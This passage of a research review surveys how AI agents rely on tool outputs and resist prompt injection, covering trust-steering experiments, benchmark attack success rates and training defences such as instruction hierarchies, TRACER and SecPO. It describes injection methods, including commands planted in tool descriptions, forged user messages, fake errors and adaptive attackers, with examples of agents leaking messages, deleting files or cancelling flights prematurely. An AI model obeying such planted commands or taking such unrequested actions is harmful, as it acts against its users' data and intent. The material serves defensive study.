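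### Steering trust

In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) tried to steer a model's general willingness to act on claims it cannot check. They built 2,000 conversations, each with a trusting and a distrustful reply. In one conversation, a user claims to have told the other volunteers to delete their local copies of a shared code repository, and asks for the command to overwrite the repository. The trusting reply gives the command, while the distrustful reply gives a safer version that stops if anyone has added new work. Both replies help the user, so they don't differ in whether the model refuses.

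The researchers left the model's weights unchanged and trained one direction per layer. Adding the directions made the trusting reply more likely, and subtracting them made the distrustful one more likely. None of the training conversations contained a prompt injection.

The researchers then tested six models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers plant commands in tool results. When they lowered trust in both user messages and tool results, the attack success rate fell from 33.6% to 7.1% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 14.3% to 1.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. It fell for the other four models too, although three of them started at 6% or below.

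Lowering trust in the user's messages alone gave no protection, and for Qwen3.5-9B it raised the attack success rate to 21.2%. The intervention therefore works on the text the researchers apply it to, and doesn't simply make the model cautious about everything. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that developers could set trust separately for each source, for example high for a verified user and low for web pages.

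They also checked whether the trust directions were just the known directions for refusal or for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The trust directions were nearly unrelated to both, and steering along the refusal or sycophancy directions did not reproduce the results.

The strongest reduction in trust also hurt performance on a separate set of harmless multi-step tasks. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 74.8% to 70.3%, while OLMo-3-7B's fell from 30.3% to 7.2%. At half that strength, Qwen3.5-27B lost less than a point on those tasks, but attacks on it still succeeded 20.8% of the time. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, so they don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

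These results show that researchers can control a model's reliance by changing its activations. They don't show that the same directions determine which sources an unsteered model relies on, because the researchers trained the directions specifically to change the model's replies. The directions for user messages also had little in common with those for the model's own replies, which makes a single internal setting for trust less likely.

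### Where role confusion fits

Two transcripts that Lasnier and colleagues chose as illustrations show how the two explanations differ. In the first, a web page contains a message, written as if by the user, Emma Johnson, with instructions to post her workplace messages on an outside website. The unsteered Qwen3.5-27B wrote that it needed to follow Emma's instructions, and posted the messages. It accepted that Emma had written the message, as role confusion predicts. When steered toward lower trust, the model described the message as part of the page and asked the user whether to proceed.

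In the second, a calendar entry with a similar message told the model to delete a file. With its trust raised, the model noted that the user had asked only about an event's participants, but deleted the file anyway. That looks like deference, but it doesn't rule out role confusion, because the model may still have believed that Emma wrote the message.

Role confusion could also help explain why commands in tool descriptions succeed so often. Descriptions usually come at the start of the context, near the developer's instructions, and Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b tends to perceive early text as a system message.

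Role confusion explains other results less well. Ye and colleagues argue that style outweighs tags when the two conflict. But Syed and Yasaei found that the same text succeeded half as often with general-purpose models when it was moved from the user's message to a tool description. The channel therefore matters more than it would if models judged the speaker almost entirely by style, although the move also changed the text's position and purpose. Role confusion explains the code results even less well, because a bare number has almost no style to imitate, yet its source made a large difference.

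The evidence suggests that models notice false arithmetic and defer to it anyway, at least in the Qwen models. It is still unclear whether models miss the warning signs in planted commands or see them and obey anyway. Gupta and Tembey tested role probes on newer models, but they placed the untrusted text in user messages instead of real tool results and call the test exploratory. A more direct test would apply role probes to runs in which a model remarks that a command is outside the user's request and then obeys it. If the probes classify the command as user text, the model has probably mistaken its source, whereas a tool-text classification would mean that the model identified the source correctly and still obeyed.

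## Do more capable models rely on their inputs more wisely?

If models accept false results because they know too little or reason poorly, they should accept fewer as they improve. In some tests, larger models do usually adopt fewer false tool results, and models that reason before answering adopt fewer still. But four frontier models adopted about half of the plausible errors in a search test, and agents that use tools more competently can be easier to attack.

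Greater ability may not give a model reason to defer less. A model that improves from 80% to 95% accuracy should still defer to a tool that is right 99% of the time. This changes only if the model becomes more accurate than the tool or gets better at telling which of the tool's results are wrong.

### An agent with a trained classifier

Wang and Vemuri tested whether stronger models use a fallible tool with more judgement. They asked Qwen2.5 models to assign papers from a citation network of 169,000 scientific papers to one of 40 subjects. The tool was a graph neural network, a classifier that learns from both the papers and the links between them. They compared an agent that could call this classifier against three alternatives: the classifier alone, an agent with no graph tool, and an agent with a simple lookup tool that listed up to ten linked papers and their subjects where known.

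The table shows accuracy for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. The columns group papers by how many of their linked papers share their subject. The last row counts a paper as correct if any of the three agents got it right.

| Who answers | Under 30% share the subject | 30–70% | 70% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the classifier | 29% | 44% | 71% |
| Classifier alone | 30% | 44% | 71% |
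| Agent with the lookup tool | 13% | 40% | 81% |
| Agent with no graph tool | 16% | 20% | 42% |
| Any of the three agents | 41% | 62% | 93% |

The agent's answers matched the classifier's 60% of the time when its model had 1.5 billion parameters, 97% with 3 billion and 98% with 7 billion. An even smaller model could hardly call the tool. Wang and Vemuri conclude that more capable models defer more completely rather than becoming more sceptical.

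However, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent was 12 to 28 percentage points less accurate than the classifier, so it was usually wrong when it disagreed with the classifier. The larger agents were more accurate because they deferred to the classifier more often. Without a graph tool, even the 7-billion-parameter agent was less accurate than the classifier in every group.

The main evidence that deference became harmful comes from the lookup tool. In the last group of papers, the agent with the lookup tool was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent with the classifier. Wang and Vemuri say the second agent left a better option unused. But each agent had only its own tools, so the agent with the classifier could not have chosen the lookup. The comparison shows only that its developers could have given it a better tool for these papers.

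The agent usually did not check a warning signal that was available to it, which is better evidence of poor judgement. It could request an anomaly score, and its instructions explained that a higher score meant the classifier was more likely to be wrong. Although it was allowed six calls per paper, the 7-billion-parameter agent made exactly one call in 83% of cases and accepted the classifier's label. Wang and Vemuri did not test how well the score predicted errors, so it is unclear how much checking it would have helped.

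The trend also rests on a narrow range of models. Agreement barely changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so nearly all of the increase comes from one step between two small models of one family. The prompt told the agents to gather evidence with tools before answering, which encouraged them to call the classifier but not necessarily to accept its label. Two models from other families, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, agreed with the classifier only 53% and 60% of the time. They were right on 32% and 36% of papers, while the classifier was right on 49%, so they too would have gained by deferring more.

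### Larger models and longer reasoning

The 14-model study by Yang and colleagues covers larger models and allows five comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The table shows how often each model adopted plausible errors, with the smaller model first.

| Models | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B and 235B | 81.9%, 75.7% | 42.2%, 38.6% | 52.2%, 37.9% |
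| Qwen3 30B and 235B (thinking) | 63.1%, 57.7% | 32.5%, 35.5% | 39.4%, 19.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B and 31B | 78.9%, 66.0% | 61.4%, 22.5% | 21.0%, 20.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano and mini | 83.4%, 72.0% | 40.5%, 23.9% | 60.4%, 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | 81.4%, 77.2% | 54.9%, 28.6% | 54.6%, 58.0% |

The larger model adopted fewer errors in 13 of the 15 comparisons. In the search comparisons, the larger models' error adoption rate was 4 to 13 points lower, but they also answered 9 to 21 points more of the questions correctly without searching, which gave them more chances to detect a false answer. The override rate, which partly adjusts for this difference, was also lower for the larger model in four of the five search comparisons.

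Being able to answer without the tool seems to help models reject false results in search but not in arithmetic. Across all 14 models, those that answered more search questions correctly without the tool tended to adopt fewer false results (rank correlation −0.72, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). For the code executor, the correlation was only −0.10. A model that can work out the right number may still adopt the executor's wrong one. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems by itself but adopted 60.4% of the executor's small errors, while Muse Glimmer solved almost the same share, 93.0%, and adopted only 4.9%.

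Reasoning made a larger difference than model size in search. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B adopted plausible search errors 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary version, and the gap for Qwen3-30B was 19 points. Greater knowledge can't explain much of this, because the thinking versions' knowledge of the answers was only 2 to 3 points higher. Their override rates were also lower, at 44.1% versus 66.4% for the larger model and 38.5% versus 75.2% for the smaller one.

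Reasoning helped less when the agent had little to reason from. In the summarising task, where the agents never saw the documents, the thinking versions adopted somewhat fewer false claims overall, but their override rates were 1 to 3 points higher. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B also adopted a slightly larger share of the code executor's large errors than the ordinary version (30.9% versus 26.8%).

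### Frontier models in the search test

Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models. The override rates here cover only questions the model answered correctly in a single attempt without searching.

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
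| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the 14-model averages of 68.0% and 56.4%, but the questions and the method differ slightly. The sample is also too small to rank the four models. Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 13.6% to 54.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, had lower rates than any of the four on the full set of questions, at 41.1% and 21.3%.

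Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable for any model. Since searching again never turned up the right answer, even a very capable model would have to rely on its memory or say that it could not settle the question. On open questions about recent events, accepting what every page says may be the best it can do. The overrides are harder to excuse, because the models had given the right answer before they searched.

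### Knowing when to stop

An agent that finds conflicting evidence can stop and ask instead of choosing a side. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents do this, using 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contains a sound task and a version with a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification. In one example, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file is labelled 2024, but the official registry lists the approved version as 2025.

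An agent passes only if it completes the sound task and stops on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents recognised the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, they cancelled before discovering that no suitable seat was available.

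Liu and colleagues report that an agent's ability to stop was largely independent of its ability to complete tasks, so they don't expect general progress to close the gap. Only some of their tasks involve unreliable inputs, such as failed tools and conflicting records, while others involve missing details or dangerous requests. The result is still relevant because doubting an input does little good if the agent acts on it before saying so.

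### Why a better agent can be easier to attack

Planted commands pose a different problem, because a model needs some skill to carry them out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* on 2,000 attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They ran real tools, some benign and some malicious, and checked whether the agent had actually done what the attacker wanted, such as altering a file. Attacks succeeded 40.4% of the time on average.

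They conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, and say that two earlier benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, found the same. They attribute this to attacks exploiting the same skills that make an agent useful to its user. For example, to obey a tool description that tells it to end a running program, an agent has to understand the instruction, find the right tool and call it correctly.

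Across the ten models, those that completed more user tasks under attack also tended to have higher attack success rates (rank correlation 0.75). DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rates of both, completing 86.4% of user tasks while 60.9% of attacks succeeded. But part of this correlation may come from models that seldom call tools successfully. Zhang and colleagues counted a user task as completed if the agent called the required tools, so a model that rarely manages this will score low on both measures even if it isn't cautious.

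Stronger models are not always less safe. GPT-5 completed more tasks than the older and smaller GPT-4o mini (84.3% versus 72.0%), and attacks on it succeeded less often. The table shows success rates for the five basic attacks and the average for all twelve types, which include combinations.

| Attack | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| A tool description contains a command | 2.6% | 48.9% |
| A tool asks for information it doesn't need | 95.0% | 98.8% |
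| A tool return claims to come from the user | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| A tool return reports a false error and gives a command as the fix | 64.9% | 1.3% |
| A retrieved document contains a command | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Average of all twelve types | 58.6% | 37.2% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed a malicious tool that posed as the user or invented an error, which are cases the instruction hierarchy covers. GPT-5 obeyed commands in tool descriptions far more often than GPT-4o mini did, and here the explanation based on skill looks stronger. Besides GPT-5, these commands worked on Claude Sonnet 4 (66.9% of the time), Gemini 2.5 Flash (52.5%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (18.4%). They worked at most 4.9% of the time on the other six models.

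Requests for unnecessary information exploit a model's ordinary competence even more directly. A malicious tool might require the name of the language model calling it. Filling in required fields is part of using any tool, and nothing in the request looks like a command to change the task.

### Prompt injection in newer models

The models in that benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist planted commands much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. A single attempt against Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% for Sonnet 4.6. After 100 attempts, its rate was still close to zero.

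In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on Fable 5, the general-release version of the same model, succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Progress was not uniform, though, because Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on its coding and computer-use safety tests.

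Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's figures for October 2026. GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy but only 97.13% of indirect attacks, which come through outside content such as web pages. About one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded.

The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, ten would have been enough to reach 86%, so the model evidently withstood some attacks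 however often they were repeated. A single average does not distinguish these attacks from ones that work quickly.

Developers train newer models to resist prompt injection while also making them more capable, and the published figures don't separate the two effects, so these results don't show that capability itself made the models safer. The figures also come from different tests, so comparing GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate with Fable 5's 0.41% is a poor way to judge which model is harder to attack.

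### Resisting commands and doubting facts

A model can become much better at resisting commands without becoming better at doubting false facts. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 did. Yet Sonnet 5 still adopted 59.3% of the plausible false answers in Yang and colleagues' search test. Nobody ran Sonnet 4.6 on the same questions, so Sonnet 5 may have improved there too. The contrast was sharper for GPT-5.2, which resisted almost all of Choi and colleagues' ordinary planted instructions, while about half of their attacks with forged data succeeded.

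A model can use one rule about sources to reject commands in web pages on any subject, and following it usually has no downside for the user. No similar rule works for factual claims, so the model has to judge each one by its content, its source and whatever else it knows, and a false claim can look just like a true one.

Greater knowledge and longer reasoning should therefore help most with facts, as they did for Qwen3, while a firm rule about sources should help most with commands. Developers measure progress on commands more openly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on prompt injection, but its closest heading to false tool results covers a test with a broken search tool, listed among the tests of whether the model deceives users.

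## Can training teach reliance that holds against new attacks?

Developers can train a model on the kinds of mistakes described so far and reward it for avoiding them. The trained model should rely on fewer bad inputs, but that isn't enough, because it may have learned to ignore good inputs too, or to resist only the attacks it trained on. Recent methods work much better than older ones against planted commands, even kinds that weren't in the training data. Training has done less to stop models from repeating false facts.

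### Ranking instructions

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024, with three levels: system, user and tool. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), they trained models to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher-ranking ones and to ignore those that conflicted, including requests for an opposite or unrelated task. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* reports that the team used GPT-3.5 Turbo and had other language models judge the results.

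In an early outside test, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that the protection in GPT-4o mini did little against common prompt injections, as Willison reports in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*. Rehberger advised developers not to rely on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools.

OpenAI published a successor in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a procedure. Start with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, then

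Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the developer asks for output in JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for the word "kiwi". The model can do both, so it should. If a tool return then contains an instruction to write plain prose, the model can't follow all three instructions and should ignore the one in the tool return. Taken literally, the procedure would also have the model follow a command in a tool return whenever it conflicts with no other instruction, which the Model Spec does not allow.

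Each training task consists of a high-ranking instruction, a short Python program that grades the response, and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. Training then works as follows:

1. An attacker, which is a language model without safety guardrails, writes a message for the slot that tries to make the model break the high-ranking instruction.
2. The attacker tries the message on the current version of the model, sees whether the response passed, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts.
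3. The model answers the final version several times, and the program grades each answer.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the passing answers more likely.

The tasks are deliberately easy, such as keeping a PIN secret or using only letters, so a failure almost always means that the model followed the wrong instruction. One group of tasks uses harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the high-ranking instruction says is not confidential. The model fails these tasks if it refuses.

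Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini this way. Across 16 tests, the average share of attacks and conflicts it handled correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal set of prompt injections, the share rose from 44% to 100%. Scores on science and mathematics questions barely changed, but its answers to ordinary chat requests beat those of o1, an older model, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

The harmless requests were essential, though a developer who measured only resistance to attacks would have chosen the model trained without them. That model resisted slightly more attacks (95.7%), but its score on tests of unnecessary refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

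Other researchers have made training pairs without using a language model as judge. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* starts with two conflicting instructions for processing a text. A program carries out each instruction, producing a right answer and a wrong answer for the model to learn from.

### Learning from right and wrong documents

A model can't use a ranking of roles to decide whether to believe a document, so researchers have tried training models on a mix of correct and incorrect documents.

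*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) calls the goal "situated faithfulness". In one version of its method, the model answers once from memory and once from the document, checks the document against the facts behind its own answer, and then reasons to a final choice. To create training examples, the researchers took questions the model got wrong, gave it a correct document and had it explain why the document was right. They also used questions the model got right, so that it would learn when to keep its own answer. An alternative method estimates the model's confidence in each answer and uses a fixed rule to choose between them.

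Training needs both wrong arguments for the model to resist and right ones for it to accept. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared models trained on only one kind with models trained on both. Models trained only to resist largely lost the ability to accept corrections, and models trained only to accept became easier to mislead. Models trained on both had the best overall accuracy. They also did better in discussions between a strong and a weak model, where the result otherwise depended on which model spoke first.

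Yang and colleagues applied several standard training methods to search agents. They used factual questions, many with answers that change over time, and paired them with synthetic search results:

- Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate successful runs with correct results. A second version added successful runs in which the model had resisted a false result.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of responses to the same false result and taught the model to prefer the one that resisted it.
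- Reinforcement learning rewarded right answers, whether the search results were correct or false.
- On-policy distillation had the model write its own responses and learn from a teacher model's predictions for each token.

They then tested the models on the FreshQA questions from their main study. Each cell in the table shows accuracy with correct search results, followed by the adoption rate for plausible errors.

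| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning with resistance examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8%, 83.1% | 90.7%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 78.4% | 92.1%, 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5%, 68.8% | 85.6%, 78.6% | 93.8%, 67.4% | 94.7%, 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5%, 67.2% | 91.9%, 71.6% | 95.2%, 66.1% | 95.5%, 68.1% |

DPO was the only one of these methods that lowered adoption of false answers in all three models. The largest drop was 4.7 percentage points, in Qwen3-30B, which also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when the search results were correct. Even if every false answer it avoided became a right one, DPO would raise that model's overall accuracy only if more than about 27% of search results were false (1.7 / (1.7 + 4.7)).

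Fine-tuning on examples of resistance made two of the models adopt more errors. Reinforcement learning also increased error adoption, although it kept accuracy nearly unchanged. The researchers tried distillation on a smaller model, Gemma-4-12B, and all three saved versions adopted more errors and were less accurate than the original.

A simple instruction worked about as well as the best of this training. When Yang and colleagues told six models to check conflicting results with further tool calls, average adoption in search fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, and accuracy with correct results stayed at 94.2%.

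One likely reason for the poor results is that the models had no way to find the right answer. Training cannot make a model find evidence that its tools never return, and a reward for accuracy favours deference when that evidence is missing. In the FreshQA test, every search result supported the false answer. By contrast, Yang, Zeng and Li left a passage with the right answer in the document collection, and their training roughly halved the share of answers that false copies overturned.

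A prompting method gave results consistent with this. Wang (2025), in *Towards Reliable Agentic LLMs*, showed models a few worked examples in which the writer cross-checks the references before answering. Wang then measured each model's accuracy under whichever attack on the references hurt it most. On average, the examples raised this worst-case accuracy by 27.5 percentage points on one set of questions and by 19.9 on another, usually with no loss of accuracy when the references were sound. But cross-checking needs something reliable to check against, either another reference or the model's own knowledge.

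### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training a model to use tools can change how confident it is when it can't find the right answer. Xuan and colleagues found that training with search made a small Qwen model more confident in its wrong answers, while training with a code interpreter made it less confident in them. They compared the trained model with the same model given tools but not trained to use them, and with the model answering alone. They used only questions that all three versions got wrong.

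The model's average confidence on one set of questions rose from 85.9% to 91.1% when it received a search tool, and to 96.7% after training. On a set of mathematics problems, its average confidence fell from 97.1% to 91.3% when it received a code interpreter, and to 89.0% after training. Access to a tool changed confidence even without training, so training can't be the only cause.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message, while a search almost always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then become more confident just because it searched. They did not test this explanation separately.

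To correct the overconfidence, they trained search agents to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and used this reward:

- right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

Suppose β₁ and β₂ both equal β, and the answer has probability p of being right. As q increases, the expected reward changes at the rate 2β[p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q], which simplifies to 2β(p − q). This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected reward is highest when the model reports the answer's true chance of being right.

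The extra point for a right answer also keeps the model from settling for wrong answers given with zero confidence. An earlier reward gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, so a model that reports zero confidence (q = 0) scores 0 either way. When Xuan and colleagues used that reward, the smallest model's stated confidence became very accurate, but the model answered only 22.3% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 43.1% after ordinary training. With the new reward, it answered 45.5% correctly.

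Calibration error here is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged over ten groups of answers sorted by confidence and weighted by group size. On a set of questions unlike those in training, the smallest model's error fell from 0.610 to 0.192. The improvement largely carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search, with accuracy within a percentage point of the original. On hard competition mathematics with a code interpreter, the error fell only from 0.692 to 0.573, so the model remained badly overconfident.

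The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers did not plant false results. A model could learn to judge ordinary search results well and still trust a page that an attacker wrote to be convincing.

### The same attack in four channels

A model may also learn to resist an attack in one channel but not in another. Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (October 2026) address this weakness with a training method called *TRACER*. They tested this with mathematics word problems and small Qwen models. After the model had solved a problem, it received the attacker's text, or payload, as a follow-up message, a retrieved document, a tool output or a message from another agent.

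Each payload offered a different and wrong line of reasoning, gave a supposedly verified final answer, or told the model to ignore its earlier reasoning. The researchers counted only problems that the model had solved before the attack. An attack succeeded if the model's next answer was wrong, even if it wasn't the answer the attacker wanted.

The experiment began with six saved versions of a model that had trained only against attacks in follow-up messages. Those attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time, but the same payloads succeeded 53.0% of the time when delivered as retrieved documents. A developer who tested only follow-up messages would have greatly overestimated the protection.

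#### How TRACER trains a model

TRACER makes the channel part of the training:

1. The model solves a problem, and the software keeps its reasoning and answer.
2. The software chooses a channel from those included in the training and puts a payload into that channel's format.
3. The model reads the payload and answers again.
4. A reward scores the second response, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model.

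About 15% of the training examples are harmless, so the model can't do well by rejecting everything. The reward has five parts:

| Part | Weight | What it rewards or penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.25 | Rewards a right second answer |
| Process | 0.25 | Rewards valid steps in the second solution |
| Anchors | 0.20 | Rewards a second solution that still supports the statements in the first |
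| Evidence | 0.20 | Rewards keeping a right answer against invalid evidence, or using valid evidence to correct a wrong one |
| Length | 0.10 | Penalises right answers that are much longer than the first |

Mishra and colleagues also add a term that keeps the model's reasoning steady under attack. It compares the probabilities the model gives the tokens of key statements in its first solution before and after the attack, and training pushes the later probabilities towards the earlier ones. The term applies only if the first answer was right and the new evidence is invalid, since otherwise it would train the model to keep its mistakes.

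Training a 3-billion-parameter model on attacks in retrieved documents cut the success rate of attacks in that channel from 65.5% to 6.1%. Most of the drop came from rewarding only right answers, which lowered the rate to 21.3%. The five-part reward lowered it to 13.8%, and the added term brought it down to 6.1%.

A reward for right answers worked here but failed in Yang and colleagues' search experiment. A model can redo a mathematics problem to find out whether the payload is wrong, whereas the search agents often had no way to check.

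#### Transfer between channels

Mishra and colleagues define the transfer gap as

transfer gap = attack success rate in the tested channel − attack success rate in the training channel.

The table shows attack success rates for several training methods. A positive gap means some of the protection did not carry over. For the model trained on documents, the gap for tool outputs is 25.7% − 6.1%, or 19.6 percentage points.

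| Model and training channel | Follow-up | Document | Tool output | Agent message | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 41.4% | 65.5% | 59.4% | 46.5% | 53.2% |
| 3B, documents | 14.5% | 6.1% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 18.2% |
| 3B, tool outputs | 20.0% | 20.2% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 17.8% |
| 3B, agent messages | 19.6% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 18.4% | 20.0% |
| 3B, documents and tool outputs | 11.3% | 5.2% | 21.7% | 17.5% | 13.9% |
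| 7B, untrained | 9.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% | 16.8% | 24.3% |
| 7B, documents, one pass through the data | 5.2% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 8.5% | 9.4% |

Training in any one channel helped in all four, but unevenly. Training on documents gave strong protection in that channel and less in the others, while training on tool outputs gave moderate protection in all four. Training on both produced the lowest average rate for the smaller model. For the larger model, two more passes through the data raised the average to 10.8%, so Mishra and colleagues recommend testing all the channels to decide when to stop training. Each rate comes from at most 200 problems, and they caution against reading much into small differences.

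Syed and Yasaei found that planted commands usually worked less well through a tool than in a user's message, the opposite of what Mishra and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and attacks, and Mishra and colleagues sent their follow-up messages after the model had committed to an answer. The most dangerous channel probably varies from case to case, which is another reason to train and test on several.

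#### Useful evidence and new attacks

The trained model still used good inputs. When one document, tool output or agent message contained both useful evidence and an attack, the model answered 81% to 83% of problems correctly. The attack overturned 13.8% to 17.5% of answers that were right with the evidence alone, compared with 46.3% to 58.1% before training.

The trained model also resisted attacks it had not seen. Reworded payloads in documents succeeded 10.0% of the time. Payloads written to exploit what the training had taught the model succeeded 23.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the untrained model. But the researchers wrote these attacks from templates and did not let an attacker keep improving them.

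Another result suggests that the protection depends heavily on how the text is presented. When Mishra and colleagues removed both the document formatting and a system prompt about retrieved content, the attack success rate rose from 5.5% to 60.5%. Removing only one raised it to 10% or 11%. The model seems to need at least one sign that it is reading a document to resist most of the attacks.

The setting also favoured the defence, because the model had written a correct solution before it received the payload. A search agent usually has no such solution to return to. On general-knowledge questions, the trained 3-billion-parameter models still resisted most attacks but answered few questions correctly in the first place.

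### Attackers who adapt

Defenders often test a trained model on a fixed list of attacks, which can make it look more secure than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their automated attackers proposed a text, scored how close it came to success, kept the best versions and tried again. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

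Three of the 12 defences relied on training. One of them, Meta-SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but an adaptive attack raised this to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier research on image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks against the classifier throughout training worked better, but it protected only against attacks similar to those used in training.

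#### A reply from the defenders

The lead designer of Meta-SecAlign has since tried this approach in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Meta-SecAlign trains a model by hiding a second instruction in the text that accompanies a user's request, then using DPO to make the model prefer an answer that follows the user over one that follows the hidden instruction. *SecPO* identifies two weaknesses in this method. The first is that the hidden instructions come from simple templates.

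The second is that DPO keeps the model close to its original version so that it doesn't lose its other abilities. The original version often follows instructions hidden in the text, so DPO also keeps the model close to the behaviour that the training is meant to remove.

Chen and colleagues compare the model instead with how the original would respond if the hidden instruction weren't there. An ideal model would satisfy

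P_ideal(answer | text with injection) = P_original(answer | text without injection).

The researchers can calculate the right-hand side because they added the injection themselves. For each pair of answers, their loss is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and

m = β[ln(P(good | injected) / P_original(good | clean)) − ln(P(bad | injected) / P_original(bad | clean))].

DPO uses the same formula with "injected" in place of "clean". Suppose the original model prefers the good answer by 100 to 1 without the injection and the bad answer by 100 to 1 with it. The training signal is proportional to σ(−m). With β = 0.1, the value the researchers used, it starts at 0.50 under DPO and 0.72 under SecPO. Once the model prefers the good answer by 100 to 1 even with the injection, the signal has fallen to 0.28 under DPO but only to 0.50 under SecPO, so SecPO pushes the model away from the bad answer for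 longer.

They also replaced the templates with attacks tailored to the model. For each training example, an attacker model wrote eight injections per round, tried them on the current version of the model, and used a judge's comments to improve them. After 30 rounds, the model trained on the best of the 240 attempts. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers then reused the saved attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The table below shows the results. All rows except the last show attack success rates, and the general instruction tests are not agent tasks.

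| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attacker, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| General instructions, same kind of attacker, 800 attempts | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| General instructions, attacker trained with reinforcement learning, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without attacks | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

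Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all the fixed attacks but gave almost no protection against the adaptive attacker. SecPO made both kinds of attack succeed less often, with no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks. Its training included no agent tasks and none of the adaptive methods in the table, so these results are good evidence that it resists new attacks.

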